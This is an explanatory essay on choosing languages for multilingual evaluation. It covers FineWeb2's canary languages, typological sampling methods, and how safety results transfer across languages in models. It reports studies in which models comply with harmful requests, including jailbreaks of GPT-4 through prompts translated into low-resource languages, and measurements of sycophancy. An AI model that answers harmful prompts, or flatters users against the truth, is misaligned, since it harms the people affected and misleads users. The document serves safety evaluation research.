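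Resource level doesn't seem to predict which languages benefit from a given step. Removing duplicate pages raised the Russian score from 18.6 to 20.1 but lowered the French score from 18.3 to 18.0, though both are high-resource languages. Penedo and colleagues saw no pattern by resource level either. Their detailed tables for each step leave out Hindi, Swahili and Telugu, so it is hard to tell how much the two low-resource canaries gained.

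### The check on five other languages

Good results in the nine canaries prove little, because the team adjusted its formulas until they worked there. To find out whether the formulas worked elsewhere, the team needed held-out languages, which are languages that play no part in development and serve only to check the result. They used German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese. In each, they trained a model on FineWeb2, one on unfiltered Common Crawl text and one on each of two other multilingual datasets, CulturaX and HPLT2. The scores run from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect result:

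| Held-out language | FineWeb2 | Unfiltered | CulturaX | HPLT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 17.0 | 13.9 | 16.4 | **17.1** |
| Indonesian | 20.3 | 17.9 | 20.5 | **22.4** |
| Italian | **18.6** | 13.7 | 17.3 | 17.8 |
| Japanese | **21.8** | 16.1 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| Vietnamese | **21.1** | 17.1 | 19.2 | 19.7 |

FineWeb2 beat unfiltered text in all five held-out languages and came first in three. It lost narrowly in German and by more in Indonesian. Penedo and colleagues report that FineWeb2 did better than earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of all 14 languages. If both counts use the same comparison datasets, it won in eight of the nine canary languages and three of the five held-out ones. The method may therefore work a bit better in the languages it was designed around, but there are too few languages to tell. If three losses fell at random among 14 languages, two or more would land in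 the held-out five about 27 percent of the time.

I would trust this check for large, well-supported languages and not much further. Penedo and colleagues could only hold out languages with enough reliable tasks, which tend to be languages with a lot of text. Of the held-out languages, German has the third-largest amount of text in the finished dataset, Japanese has the fourth, and the other three are in the top twelve. The dataset covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. Penedo and colleagues say the check supports the usefulness of their data in more than 1,000 languages, but it provides no evidence about a language like Hausa.

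### What went wrong in smaller languages

Dagbani, a language from the same family as Swahili, has around a million native speakers and little presence on the web. At one stage of the project, the FineWeb2 team had 2 terabytes of text labelled as Dagbani, most of which was English and German. That was more text than the finished dataset has in French.

FineWeb2 uses a filter that removes pages lacking a language's most common words, which should have caught the pages mislabelled as Dagbani. But the team had taken its word lists from Wikipedia, and the Dagbani Wikipedia contained so much untranslated English that common English words got onto the Dagbani list. After the team cleaned up the Wikipedia text and made a new list, the filter removed over 99 percent of the supposed Dagbani pages.

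Small languages are prone to this even when the language identifier is very accurate. For example, a language might account for one web page in 100,000. The identifier might correctly label 95 percent of its pages and wrongly give its label to only one in 10,000 pages in other languages. Because there are so many pages in other languages, the mislabelled pages would outnumber the correctly labelled ones by more than ten to one, and only about 9 percent of the pages with that label would be in the language. The problem is worst for a small language with a large, closely related neighbour.

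To measure contamination, Penedo and colleagues listed words that are common in one language and rare in all others. A language's contamination score is the share of its pages that contain none of its listed words. About a third of some 1,900 languages scored above 10 percent. For these languages, the team added another filter that removes pages with none of the listed words, unless the web address suggests they are in the right language.

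Native speakers then labelled 2,000 pages for each of three languages. The extra filter raised the share of pages in the right language from 69 to 95 percent for Bavarian, from 2 to 27 percent for Gilaki (spoken in northern Iran), and from 2 to 4 percent for Moroccan Arabic. Pages in the right language can also be narrow in content. In 70 percent of the language and script combinations, more than half of the pages come from Wikipedia or Bible-related sites.

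The canary languages gave some warning of this problem, since the Swahili model improved when the FineWeb2 team removed most of the Swahili pages. But none of the nine is as easily confused with a language that has far more web text as Gilaki is with Persian. Telugu has its own script, and Swahili has no close relative with far more text online. The team learned how large the problem was by looking at data from the small languages themselves.

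### Choosing a method and certifying a model

Canary languages suit a developer who wants to know which of two versions of a safety-training dataset is better. The developer trains a model on each and compares the unsafe-response rates in nine languages, which is very close to what the FineWeb2 team did. If the LLM judge misses a fifth of the unsafe answers in Swahili, it will probably miss about a fifth for both models, and the safer model will still have the lower measured rate. *Soteria* (2025), which proposes adjusting language-specific parameters to make models safer, reports comparisons of this kind. The adjusted models gave fewer unsafe answers than the originals in high-, medium- and low-resource languages.

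If the developer wants to announce that a model is safe in 100 languages, the judge's mistakes no longer cancel out, because a measured rate of 4 percent is really 5 percent. The bigger problem is the 91 languages that nobody tested. FineWeb2's formulas work in new languages because they use measurements from those languages. For example, the software calculates the cut-off for Vietnamese from the confidence scores of Vietnamese pages. A developer who tests nine languages and certifies 100 is instead assuming that the results hold in the other 91, which is like using the Thai cut-off for Lao.

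A mistake can also do more harm in safety testing than in data filtering. A badly chosen filter makes a dataset somewhat worse, which the next version can correct, but a model wrongly certified as safe may help someone do irreversible harm.

The word "canary" may encourage too much confidence. Miners took canaries underground because gas affected the birds before it affected people, so a healthy bird was a sign that the miners were safe too. Penedo and colleagues chose their canary languages for variety, and there is no reason to expect a safety problem to appear in French before it appears in Hausa. An unsafe answer in a canary language is a useful warning, but finding none is weak evidence that other languages are safe, unless the canaries are known to be among the first to fail.

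The criteria for choosing tasks would also need to change. The FineWeb2 team rejected tasks on which models did no better than guessing, because such tasks can't help anyone choose between datasets. A safety test on which no model gives an unsafe answer is also useless for comparing models, but that is the result everyone hopes for in certification.

The rule about noise has a subtler problem. With 315 prompts per language, as in MultiJail, and a true unsafe-response rate of 5 percent, the rate is only about four times its standard error, far short of the required 20. Count the safe answers instead, and the ratio is 77 for exactly the same data. (FineWeb2's noise comes from retraining models rather than from a limited number of prompts, but the ratio would behave in the same way.)

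Safety evaluators also have less reason to stop at nine languages. The FineWeb2 team had to train new models for every experiment, while safety evaluators only need to question a finished model. Hugging Face says the earlier round of task selection took 73,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). The six-language test in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* took about two hours on a consumer Apple computer, including machine translation and automatic grading. Careful translation and native-speaker grading cost far more, but a rough first test in many languages is affordable.

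### Do safety evaluators use these nine languages?

A brief search found no safety evaluation that uses the nine languages as a set or calls its test languages canaries, though one may exist. The existing benchmarks include only some of the nine. XSafety includes five, MultiJail and LinguaSafe four each, AILuminate two and M-ALERT one. None of these benchmarks includes Telugu or Turkish. Recent studies also choose their own languages. *A Translational Note* used Hindi and Swahili along with three languages that aren't canaries, and *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* used Swahili with Twi, Amharic and Hausa.

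If any safety test used the nine canary languages, it would most likely be in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. The team included at least four of FineWeb2's authors and trained the models on FineWeb2 text in 1,811 languages. They tested safety with four English benchmarks and LinguaSafe, and they acknowledge that these don't cover all the languages in their training data.

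The Apertus models' LinguaSafe results allow a rough trial of canaries in safety testing, because 4 of the benchmark's 12 languages (Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Thai) are canaries. The scores weight harmful answers by severity, and lower is better. On crime, the larger Apertus model averages 40.0 in the four canaries and 40.2 in the other eight languages, so the canaries give a good estimate of the average. But the worst score is 44.0 in Korean, which isn't a canary. For the smaller model, six of the eight other languages score worse on crime than any canary.

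LinguaSafe has five categories of harm, which gives ten comparisons across the two models. The worst language is a canary in two of them, because Thai is worst for explicit content in both models. Four languages drawn at random from the 12 would include the worst one in about three of the ten. The differences are often small, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues give no margins of error, so this is weak evidence that the canaries do worse than chance. The results still don't support using them to find a model's worst language.

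The trial is also incomplete because LinguaSafe doesn't include Swahili or Telugu, the two canary languages most likely to reveal a problem. The Apertus team tested the models by hand and found that they were more likely to confirm false medical claims in lower-resource languages.

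## How can a small set be chosen to represent many languages?

In the LinguaSafe results for the larger Apertus model, four canary languages very closely matched the average of the other eight on crime but missed the worst language. Linguists have long used one kind of sample to estimate what is typical and another to find extremes.

### How linguists sample

Ploeger and colleagues borrow a classification from the linguists Rijkhoff and Bakker, who in 1998 distinguished random, probability and variety samples.

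In a random sample, every language in the sampling frame has the same chance of being chosen. The sample could include six languages from one large family, so linguists need large random samples to get reliable results. They mostly use such samples to find out how common a feature is.

Linguists use "probability sample" to mean a set of languages that are as independent of each other as possible, while statisticians use it for any sample in which each item has a known chance of selection. Two languages with a recent common ancestor share many inherited features, so including both is a bit like counting one language twice. Independence gets harder to preserve as the sample grows, and once the sample has more languages than the sampling frame has families, at least two of them must be related.

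A variety sample covers as many different kinds of language as possible, including very unusual ones. It suits a linguist who wants to know whether a supposed universal rule has exceptions. More languages are generally better, since each added language might have a rare property. FineWeb2's nine canary languages are closest to a variety sample.

Most language samples in language technology are convenience samples. In their earlier survey, Ploeger and colleagues found 110 papers that described their languages as typologically diverse (varied in grammatical structure). The median paper used 11 languages. English appeared in 63 papers and German in 60, but no language from the Americas appeared in more than 10. One paper described English, French and Spanish as typologically diverse. Many papers gave no reason for their selection, and in most of the others, the researchers chose the languages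 first and described their diversity afterwards.

A skewed selection of languages can distort an average even if every score is correct. Ploeger and colleagues give an example from XTREME-R, a popular collection of multilingual tests. One of its tasks covers 11 languages, and 10 of these rely heavily on suffixes to build word forms. The language model XLM-R Large averages 47.9 in those 10 and scores 24.6 in the remaining language, which uses suffixes much less. The plain average is 45.8, but it drops to 36.2 if the two grammatical types count equally. The 36.2 is also unreliable because the second group has only one language, but the difference shows how much the plain average depends on the choice of languages.

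### Why one language per family is a weak rule

A common approach is to choose languages from different families. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of how safety and language are connected inside models, used eight languages that vary in family and script: English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Half of them are Indo-European, so the set follows this approach only loosely.

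Strictly choosing languages from different families would not guarantee variety either. Grambank is a database that describes the grammar of 2,467 languages. For each language, Ploeger and colleagues looked up which other language shared the most grammatical features with it. In 32.42 percent of cases, that language belonged to a different family. Some of these matches were inevitable, because a language with no known relatives, such as Basque, can only have its closest match in another family. But such languages are a small minority, so an evaluator could easily pick languages from two families and get two very similar grammars.

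The rule also doesn't specify which member of a family to choose. Dutch, German and Hindi could each represent Indo-European, although Dutch is far more like German than like Hindi. In most of the 25 largest families in Grambank, two members share on average less than 60 percent of their grammatical feature values. Families also range in size from one language to more than 1,000 in Niger-Congo, which some linguists doubt is a real family. Creoles, which grew out of contact between several languages, are hard to place in any family, so samplers sometimes leave them out. Doing so in a safety evaluation would exclude Haitian Creole, which has millions of speakers.

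Language family is still informative, since the closest language is a relative in the other two thirds of cases, but it isn't a good substitute for looking at the grammar.

### Measuring the distance between two languages

Linguists usually avoid choosing languages by their grammar because it would make their studies circular. For example, a linguist who picks languages by word order can't then use them to report how varied word order is. An evaluator studies a model's answers, so Ploeger and colleagues (final version in *Computational Linguistics*, March 2026) see no circularity in sampling by grammar directly.

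They know of only two earlier attempts. Dahl (2008) removed the less well documented language from every pair that was too similar, which favours languages that linguists have already studied a lot. Stoll and Bickel (2013) clustered languages by 12 features and took the most typical member of each cluster. The newer method uses many more features and can handle missing data.

Ploeger and colleagues first turn each language into a row of numbers, using its answers to Grambank's 195 questions, such as whether it has definite or specific articles. Most questions have yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 and 0. Six questions about word order allow more answers, so they convert these to yes-or-no features, for a total of 209 features. They count unknown answers as missing and drop any language with more than 25 percent of its answers missing. They also drop entries that stand for a group of languages.

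The second step is to calculate a distance for each pair of languages:

distance = √( d ÷ s × n )

Here *d* is the total number of features, *s* is the number known for both languages, and *n* is the number of those on which the two languages differ. (The paper writes *n* as a sum of squared differences, which is the same thing when every value is 0 or 1.)

Suppose a database has 200 features, 150 of them are known for both languages, and the languages differ on 48 of those. Scaling up to all 200 features gives 48 × 200 ÷ 150 = 64, and the distance is the square root of that, 8. Without this correction for missing answers, the distance would be 6.9, and poorly documented languages would look closer to all others than they are. The correction assumes that two languages differ on the unknown features as often as on the known ones. This is hard to verify, but the limit of 25 percent missing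 answers keeps the possible error fairly small.

The earlier survey by Ploeger and colleagues used typological distances from another database, on a scale from 0 to 1. Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese. By this measure, Danish is nearly as far from Spanish, a distant relative, as from Japanese, which is unrelated.

### MaxSum and MaxMin

The third step is to choose a sample whose languages are far apart. Trying every combination is hopeless, since there are more than 10^45 ways to choose 20 languages out of 1,506. Ploeger and colleagues use two shortcuts, MaxSum and MaxMin, which add one language at a time and don't always find the best possible set. Both start with the language that has the largest total distance to all the others, and then add the language furthest from it. After that they differ:

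- MaxSum adds the language with the largest sum of distances to the languages already in the sample.
- MaxMin adds the language that is furthest from its nearest neighbour in the sample.

Here is an invented example in which an evaluator can afford to test three of four languages:

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 9 | 5 | 24 |
| B | 10 | – | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| C | 9 | 2 | – | 5 | 16 |
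| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | – | 15 |

Language A has the largest total distance to the other languages, and B is furthest from A, so both methods begin with A and B. For the third language, MaxSum compares the sums of the distances to A and B, which are 9 + 2 = 11 for C and 5 + 5 = 10 for D, so it adds C. MaxMin compares the smaller of the two distances, which is 2 for C and 5 for D, so it adds D.

The MaxSum sample contains both B and C, which are very similar, because C's great distance from A outweighs its closeness to B. The MaxMin sample has no close pairs and includes D, which is equally far from all the others. Ploeger and colleagues treat MaxSum, which selects outliers, as a form of variety sampling and recommend it for worst-case estimates. They treat MaxMin as a form of probability sampling and recommend it for claims about the average.

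"Worst case" is a loose description, however, because the average over a MaxSum sample is only an average over languages with unusual grammar.

### Do the samples predict the true average?

Ploeger and colleagues tested the two methods on tasks that already had results in many languages, so they could compare each sample's average with the average across all those languages. The first task was to sort Bible verses into six topics, such as faith and violence. They had scores for four models in 1,506 languages and drew samples of 20 languages. The second task was translation into English by the model NLLB-200, from 89 languages written in the Latin script. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

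They compared MaxSum and MaxMin with a convenience sample of the languages that appear most often in "typologically diverse" papers. They also drew three kinds of random sample: a simple random sample, one spread over language families, and one spread over genera, which are smaller groups of close relatives such as the Germanic languages. The figures for random samples are averages over ten draws.

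| Model | All languages | Convenience | Random | Random by family | Random by genus | MaxMin | MaxSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT (topics) | 13.7 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| XLM-R Base (topics) | 11.0 | 56.8 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| XLM-R Large (topics) | 10.1 | 59.7 | 12.4 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| Glot500-m (topics) | 14.4 | 54.6 | 16.8 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
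| NLLB-200 (translation) | 32.7 | 46.6 | 34.7 | 32.7 | 33.0 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Convenience sampling was very inaccurate. For XLM-R Large, it gave an average of 59.7, nearly six times the true average of 10.1. Blind guessing among six equally common topics would score about 17, so the models evidently couldn't do the task at all in most of the 1,506 languages. XLM-R was trained on text in 100 languages, which probably include nearly all the popular languages in the convenience sample. A good part of the gap may therefore depend on whether a language was in the training data. But when Ploeger and colleagues repeated the test using only languages from each model's training data, the convenience sample still gave averages that were too high.

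MaxSum underestimated the true average in every row, as a cautious estimate should. MaxMin matched the true average exactly for mBERT and was within about a point for Glot500-m and translation, but was 3.5 points too high for XLM-R Large.

The random samples also came close on average. Over ten draws, sampling by genus averaged 10.3 for XLM-R Large, much nearer the true value than MaxMin's 13.6, and sampling by family was almost exact for translation. But an evaluator draws only once, and a single draw is usually less accurate than the average of ten. Going by the reported spread, a single draw by genus would typically miss by about 3 points for XLM-R Large and 1 point for translation, compared with 3.5 and 1.2 for MaxMin. For Glot500-m, such a draw would again miss by about 3 points, while MaxMin missed by only half a point.

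MaxMin therefore seems about as accurate as one careful random draw, and sometimes more accurate. The evidence is weaker than the five rows suggest, because the four topic models share the same 20 MaxMin languages. MaxMin clearly improves on convenience sampling, but an evaluator could get most of that improvement by drawing languages at random from a list. A random draw also lets the evaluator calculate a margin of error, which isn't possible with MaxMin's single fixed sample.

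These are older models, published between 2019 and 2023, and the tasks measure capability, so a safety test could give quite different results. A model that hardly understands a language will fail to classify a Bible verse, but it may also fail to give a usable answer to a harmful request. If models understand languages with unusual grammar poorly, a MaxSum sample could produce many garbled but harmless replies and make a model look safer than it is. An evaluator looking for the worst case may need languages that the model understands well enough to be useful but in which it doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests. Grammar is a poor guide to finding those languages.

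### How many languages cover the grammar?

Ploeger and colleagues also measured how diverse the samples were. With 20 languages drawn from all of Grambank, they got these averages, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Sample | Distance between languages | Feature values included | Evenness of feature values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Random by family | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
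| Random by genus | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| MaxMin | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| MaxSum | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

MaxSum and MaxMin should score highest on distance because they maximise it, and Ploeger and colleagues call this column a sanity check. More surprisingly, choosing languages from different families gave no greater distance than choosing them at random.

The middle column is the share of possible feature values that occur at least once in the sample. For example, a set fully covers the question about articles if one of its languages has them and another doesn't. This share hardly rises beyond 20 languages, and Ploeger and colleagues suggest that 20 can adequately cover grammatical features. They found in an earlier survey that coverage levelled off only at about 40 in the language sets researchers had used. Researchers often add languages that resemble those they already have. MKQA, a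 set of questions in 25 languages, includes Swedish, Danish and Norwegian as well as English, German and Dutch.

Twenty languages are not necessarily enough for a reliable evaluation, because a sample can contain almost every grammatical feature and still badly misrepresent how a model performs. The convenience sample of 20 included 94 percent of feature values, yet convenience sampling gave an average for XLM-R Large that was nearly 50 points too high. Evenness distinguishes the sampling methods better than the share of feature values included, because it is low when 19 languages share one value of a feature and only one language has the other.

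### Choosing from languages that people can test

MaxSum can also select a language to add to an existing set. Ploeger and colleagues tried this with five well-known benchmarks, and for three of them it selected Tariana, a language from a remote part of northwestern Brazil. Its grammar is very different from that of the languages already covered. This choice would be almost useless for a safety evaluation, because hardly anyone could translate the prompts or grade the answers.

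Ploeger and colleagues suggest first narrowing the frame, the list of languages to sample from, rather than adding Tariana everywhere. They demonstrate this with Universal Dependencies, a large collection of grammatically annotated text. People had volunteered to provide data in new languages, 17 of which were in Grambank, and from these MaxSum picked Seri, a Mexican language with no known relatives. A safety evaluator could likewise list every language with an available translator and two graders, then run MaxMin on the list. The resulting sample would represent only that list, which is a small and unusual part of the world's languages.

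Some languages on the list may also lack a usable Grambank entry. Ploeger and colleagues could match only 105 of the 195 languages they counted in the translation benchmark FLoRes-200, and 7 of the 11 in the question-answering benchmark TyDiQA. An evaluator would have to place the unmatched languages by hand or use a different database.

### What would a distance for safety measure?

Languages also differ in ways that probably matter more for safety than grammar does. Hindi and Bhojpuri have similar grammar, so MaxMin would treat them as near-duplicates and probably leave one out. But Hindi has far more data, and a developer is much more likely to have done safety training in it. Grambank also contains nothing about culture, as Ploeger and colleagues acknowledge.

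The algorithms accept any measure of distance between languages. One demonstration uses the number of kilometres between the places where people speak each language, and the algorithms choose 20 languages spread across the globe. An evaluator could just as easily use differences in the amount of training text.

Culture is harder to put into numbers. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a safety study of groups of interacting models, chose 16 languages to cover a wide range of scores for how individualistic a society is, from 18 for Korean to 91 for English. The scores are for countries, so the study had to assign each language to one country, such as Portuguese to Brazil. The 16 still include no language from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa.

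Another option is to measure how close two languages are inside the model. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) examined how well models could use examples in one language to answer questions in another. Success correlated much more strongly with closeness inside the model than with linguistic similarity. The tasks weren't about safety, but the finding suggests that grammatical distance may be a poor predictor of a model's behaviour.

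The distance between languages can also be measured in a way specific to safety. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) identified, for each language, a set of units in the model linked to safe behaviour. It then measured the overlap between two languages by dividing the number of units in both sets by the number in either. If each language had 100 such units and they shared 60, the overlap would be 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43, and the distance could be defined as 1 − 0.43, or 0.57. English overlapped a good deal with several languages, while many low-resource languages had less overlap with others. MaxMin would tend to pick those low-resource languages, which would suit an evaluator looking for gaps in safety.

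This distance also has problems. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) cautions that overlap between languages does not guarantee that safety carries over. The distances may also change with the model. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, a Llama model's internal pattern for harmful Swahili prompts partly matched its pattern for refusal in English, but in Mistral and Qwen2.5 the Swahili prompts pointed slightly the other way. A set of languages chosen for one model might therefore suit another badly, but comparing models fairly requires a common set. Outside evaluators also can't calculate these distances for a model whose internals are secret.

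No single measure of distance between languages seems likely to work for every purpose. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) found that the most predictive measure of similarity depends on the task. *Less is More* (2025), which proposes a shorter list of grammatical features, warns that any single number oversimplifies how languages are related.

A proposed distance between languages is easy to check against existing results. A safety test in 60 languages, like the one by Neuwinger and colleagues, contains 1,770 pairs. The distance is useful for choosing test languages only if pairs that are far apart differ more in their unsafe-response rates than pairs that are close together.

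### Has anyone sampled this way for safety?

No published safety evaluation seems to have chosen its languages with MaxSum or MaxMin, though one could easily have gone unnoticed. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (2026), which isn't about safety, used typological distances to check the spread of four languages it had already chosen for their grammar and writing systems.

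The closest work in safety chose languages for training. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built a guard model that covers 100 languages after training on only 13. They work at Repello AI, a company that sells AI security. They machine-translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Averaging these lists gave one point per language, and a clustering program sorted the points into eight groups. They then took one or two high-resource languages from each group. (It is unclear why there are eight groups. The paper cites the point of maximal "inertia", a measure of spread within groups, but that is always highest with a single group.)

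In *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had earlier taken a broadly similar approach to picking a subset of languages for training models to be truthful in many languages.

Bansal and Mishra tested their guard model on 11 lower-resource languages that it hadn't been trained on, including Hausa, Javanese and Georgian. The larger version's average F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms, was 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in the other 11 languages. The groups also had some predictive value. In six South Asian languages, a version trained on Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained on Chinese scored 82.7. In six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese version scored less than a point higher than the Hindi one.

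*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites Bansal and Mishra's work on CREST as evidence that alignment learned in a well-chosen subset of languages can generalise broadly. That claim goes a bit too far, because CREST is a guard model and the experiment didn't test whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. Bansal and Mishra also don't compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen at random, so the good results may come more from XLM-R's general ability than from the choice of languages.

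An evaluator could still use the idea by testing one or two languages from each group and weighting the results by group size. Including text by native speakers would be wise, because the tests in the 11 languages were all machine translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a dataset of naturally collected text, the larger CREST model scored only 56.8.

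## Do safety results in some languages hold in others?

A well-chosen set of languages is only useful if safety results carry over to languages outside it, which could happen in several ways. A model's unsafe-response rate might be about the same in Swahili as in French. The rates might differ, but the safest model in French might still be the safest in Swahili. Or the same prompts might get unsafe answers in both languages. The evidence differs for each, and most of it concerns unsafe-response rates.

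### Why researchers expected low-resource languages to be the weak point

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, October 2023) reported that GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to under 1 percent of harmful prompts in English, but to 79 percent when they were translated into low-resource languages. The 79 percent includes every prompt that got an unsafe answer in at least one of several languages, so the rate in any single language was lower. In the same month, Deng and colleagues found that harmful output was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) suggested that this might be because the usual safety training often helped high-resource languages more than low-resource ones.

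These results describe only a few models from 2023, but they shaped most of the work that followed, and many papers still cite them as if they applied to language models in general. Later studies, including Neuwinger and colleagues' work with translated prompts, have found the same pattern in some models and the opposite in others.

### Models that are least safe in English

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (May 2026) has the most detailed evidence of the opposite pattern. The researchers tested 16 models from five families, most of them at four settings that control how random the answers are, for a total of 61 configurations. They gave each configuration MultiJail's 315 prompts in all ten languages, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million answers. They repeated each prompt because a model may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next.

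GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 1 (full compliance with a harmful request) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the researchers counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe. Two of the researchers graded 300 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 and 97 percent of them.

| Family | Models | Configurations | Unsafe-response rate, all languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
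| Claude (Anthropic) | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini (Google) | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok (xAI) | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

English had the highest unsafe-response rate in 22 of the 61 configurations, while chance alone would make it the least safe language in about 6. The 22 are not independent, because configurations of the same model tend to behave alike. But the result is nearly the same with one configuration per model, with English the least safe language for 6 of 16.

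The difference is large for Grok. Averaged over its 16 configurations, the rate of unsafe answers was 22.0 percent in English, 15.4 in Javanese, 14.7 in Swahili and 12.3 in Bengali. Most of the gap comes from the versions that answer without reasoning first, which gave unsafe answers 35.4 percent of the time in English and 18.8 percent in Bengali. For the versions that reason first, the rates were 10.0 and 6.8 percent. GPT models fit the older pattern, often with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

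English also had the highest rate when the researchers pooled all 61 configurations, but this result depends heavily on which models they tested. About a quarter of the configurations use Grok, and Grok's gap between English and Bengali adds about 2.5 percentage points to the pooled gap. English could have looked much better if the study had included fewer Grok models.

The researchers checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the prompts, and found that this explains very little of the gap. They also read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from the configurations that were least safe in English, and confirmed that the typical English answer complied in detail, while its counterpart in a low-resource language was a short refusal.

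They then repeated the test with 3,080 prompts from XSafety, leaving out eight Gemini configurations because of technical errors. English was the least safe language for 22 of the remaining 53 configurations, but these were not the same 22 as on MultiJail. Eight GPT configurations were new to the group, and eight Grok configurations were no longer in it. English was the least safe language for two thirds of the GPT configurations on XSafety, but for none of them on MultiJail.

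A likely reason for the change in GPT is that XSafety doesn't include Swahili or Javanese, the languages in which GPT models do worst, so another language has to come last. This can't explain why half of the Grok configurations changed too. The XSafety test used only one answer per prompt, so chance may have contributed, and the two benchmarks also cover different kinds of harm. The researchers are probably right that the reversal isn't limited to Grok. Their replication also shows that a model's least safe language depends on which other languages are tested.

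Nobody knows why some models are less safe in English. MultiJail's prompts were originally in English and might be more effective in that wording, but most of XSafety's were originally in Chinese, and English was still the least safe language for many models on that benchmark. A model with weak safety training might also comply most readily in the language it handles best, though the study didn't test this. The researchers suggest that companies may also have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety.

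Most of the 16 models are small or fast versions rather than their developers' strongest models, and all are at least a generation old. The result is good evidence that the older pattern isn't universal, but much weaker evidence about how Grok or GPT behaves now.

### Differences that resource level can't explain

If the amount of data determined a model's safety, rates should be similar in languages that all have plenty of it. Friedrich and colleagues tested this indirectly with M-ALERT, whose five languages are all high-resource. These are the unsafe-response rates for four of their models, calculated from the shares of safe answers they report:

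| Model | English | French | German | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Mistral Small | 6.5% | 3.2% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 2.4% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 1.9% | 2.2% |

With 15,000 prompts per language, most of these differences are too large to be noise. English was already the least safe language for two of the models in this December 2024 study, well before the reversal got much attention. Llama 3 was safest in English, but its direct successor, Llama 3.1, was least safe in English.

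Much of the change seems to come from one kind of prompt. Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 45 percent of the English prompts about propaganda, but only to 2 to 7 percent of the same prompts in the other four languages. Llama 3 had done badly on these prompts in all five languages. Other gaps are also confined to one kind of prompt. Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 32 percent of the Italian prompts about tax crime, compared with 7 percent of the German ones and 1 percent of the French ones. Its overall rates in Italian, German and French were 4.5, 2.6 and 3.2 percent, and an evaluator who saw only those would not expect such a large gap.

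Ning and colleagues used LinguaSafe to compare nine models in languages with different amounts of data. Their vulnerability score runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better. Half of the score comes from the model's answers to harmful prompts and half from multiple-choice questions in which the model has to pick the unsafe prompts from a list.

The scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are hard to use. Ning and colleagues say that the average over languages should equal the average over types of harm, and for eight of the models it does. For Claude, the language scores average 15.5 and the harm scores average 12.0, so at least one of the two tables contains a mistake. Here are the average scores of the other eight models in each language:

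| Resource level | Average score by language | Average for the level |
|---|---|---|
| High | English 26.3, Vietnamese 28.3, Chinese 29.9, Czech 30.6, Russian 30.8 | 29.2 |
| Medium | Serbian 30.4, Arabic 30.6, Korean 30.7, Hungarian 31.6, Thai 31.7 | 31.0 |
| Low | Malay 28.1, Bengali 33.7 | 30.9 |

English has the best average and Bengali the worst, as one would expect from the early studies. But Malay, the other low-resource language, has the second-best average of the twelve. The gap of 5.6 points between Malay and Bengali is about three times as large as the gap between any two resource levels. If a benchmark included only one low-resource language, the choice between Malay and Bengali would determine whether having little data appeared to do harm.

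Results also vary a lot between models, which the averages don't show. Bengali is the worst language for Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Gemma 2, but GPT-4o is worst in Hungarian, DeepSeek-V3 in Serbian, Mistral 7B in Thai, and both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5 in Russian. For Qwen2.5, English is the third-worst language.

### Sycophancy in 38 languages

The strongest recent evidence that resource level matters comes from tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. The tests covered 38 languages and 33 topics, from technology to illegal activities, with 150 prompts per topic in each language. Of the languages, 19 are high-resource, 14 are low-resource, such as Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, and 5, including Khmer, Lao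 and Burmese, are almost absent from the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

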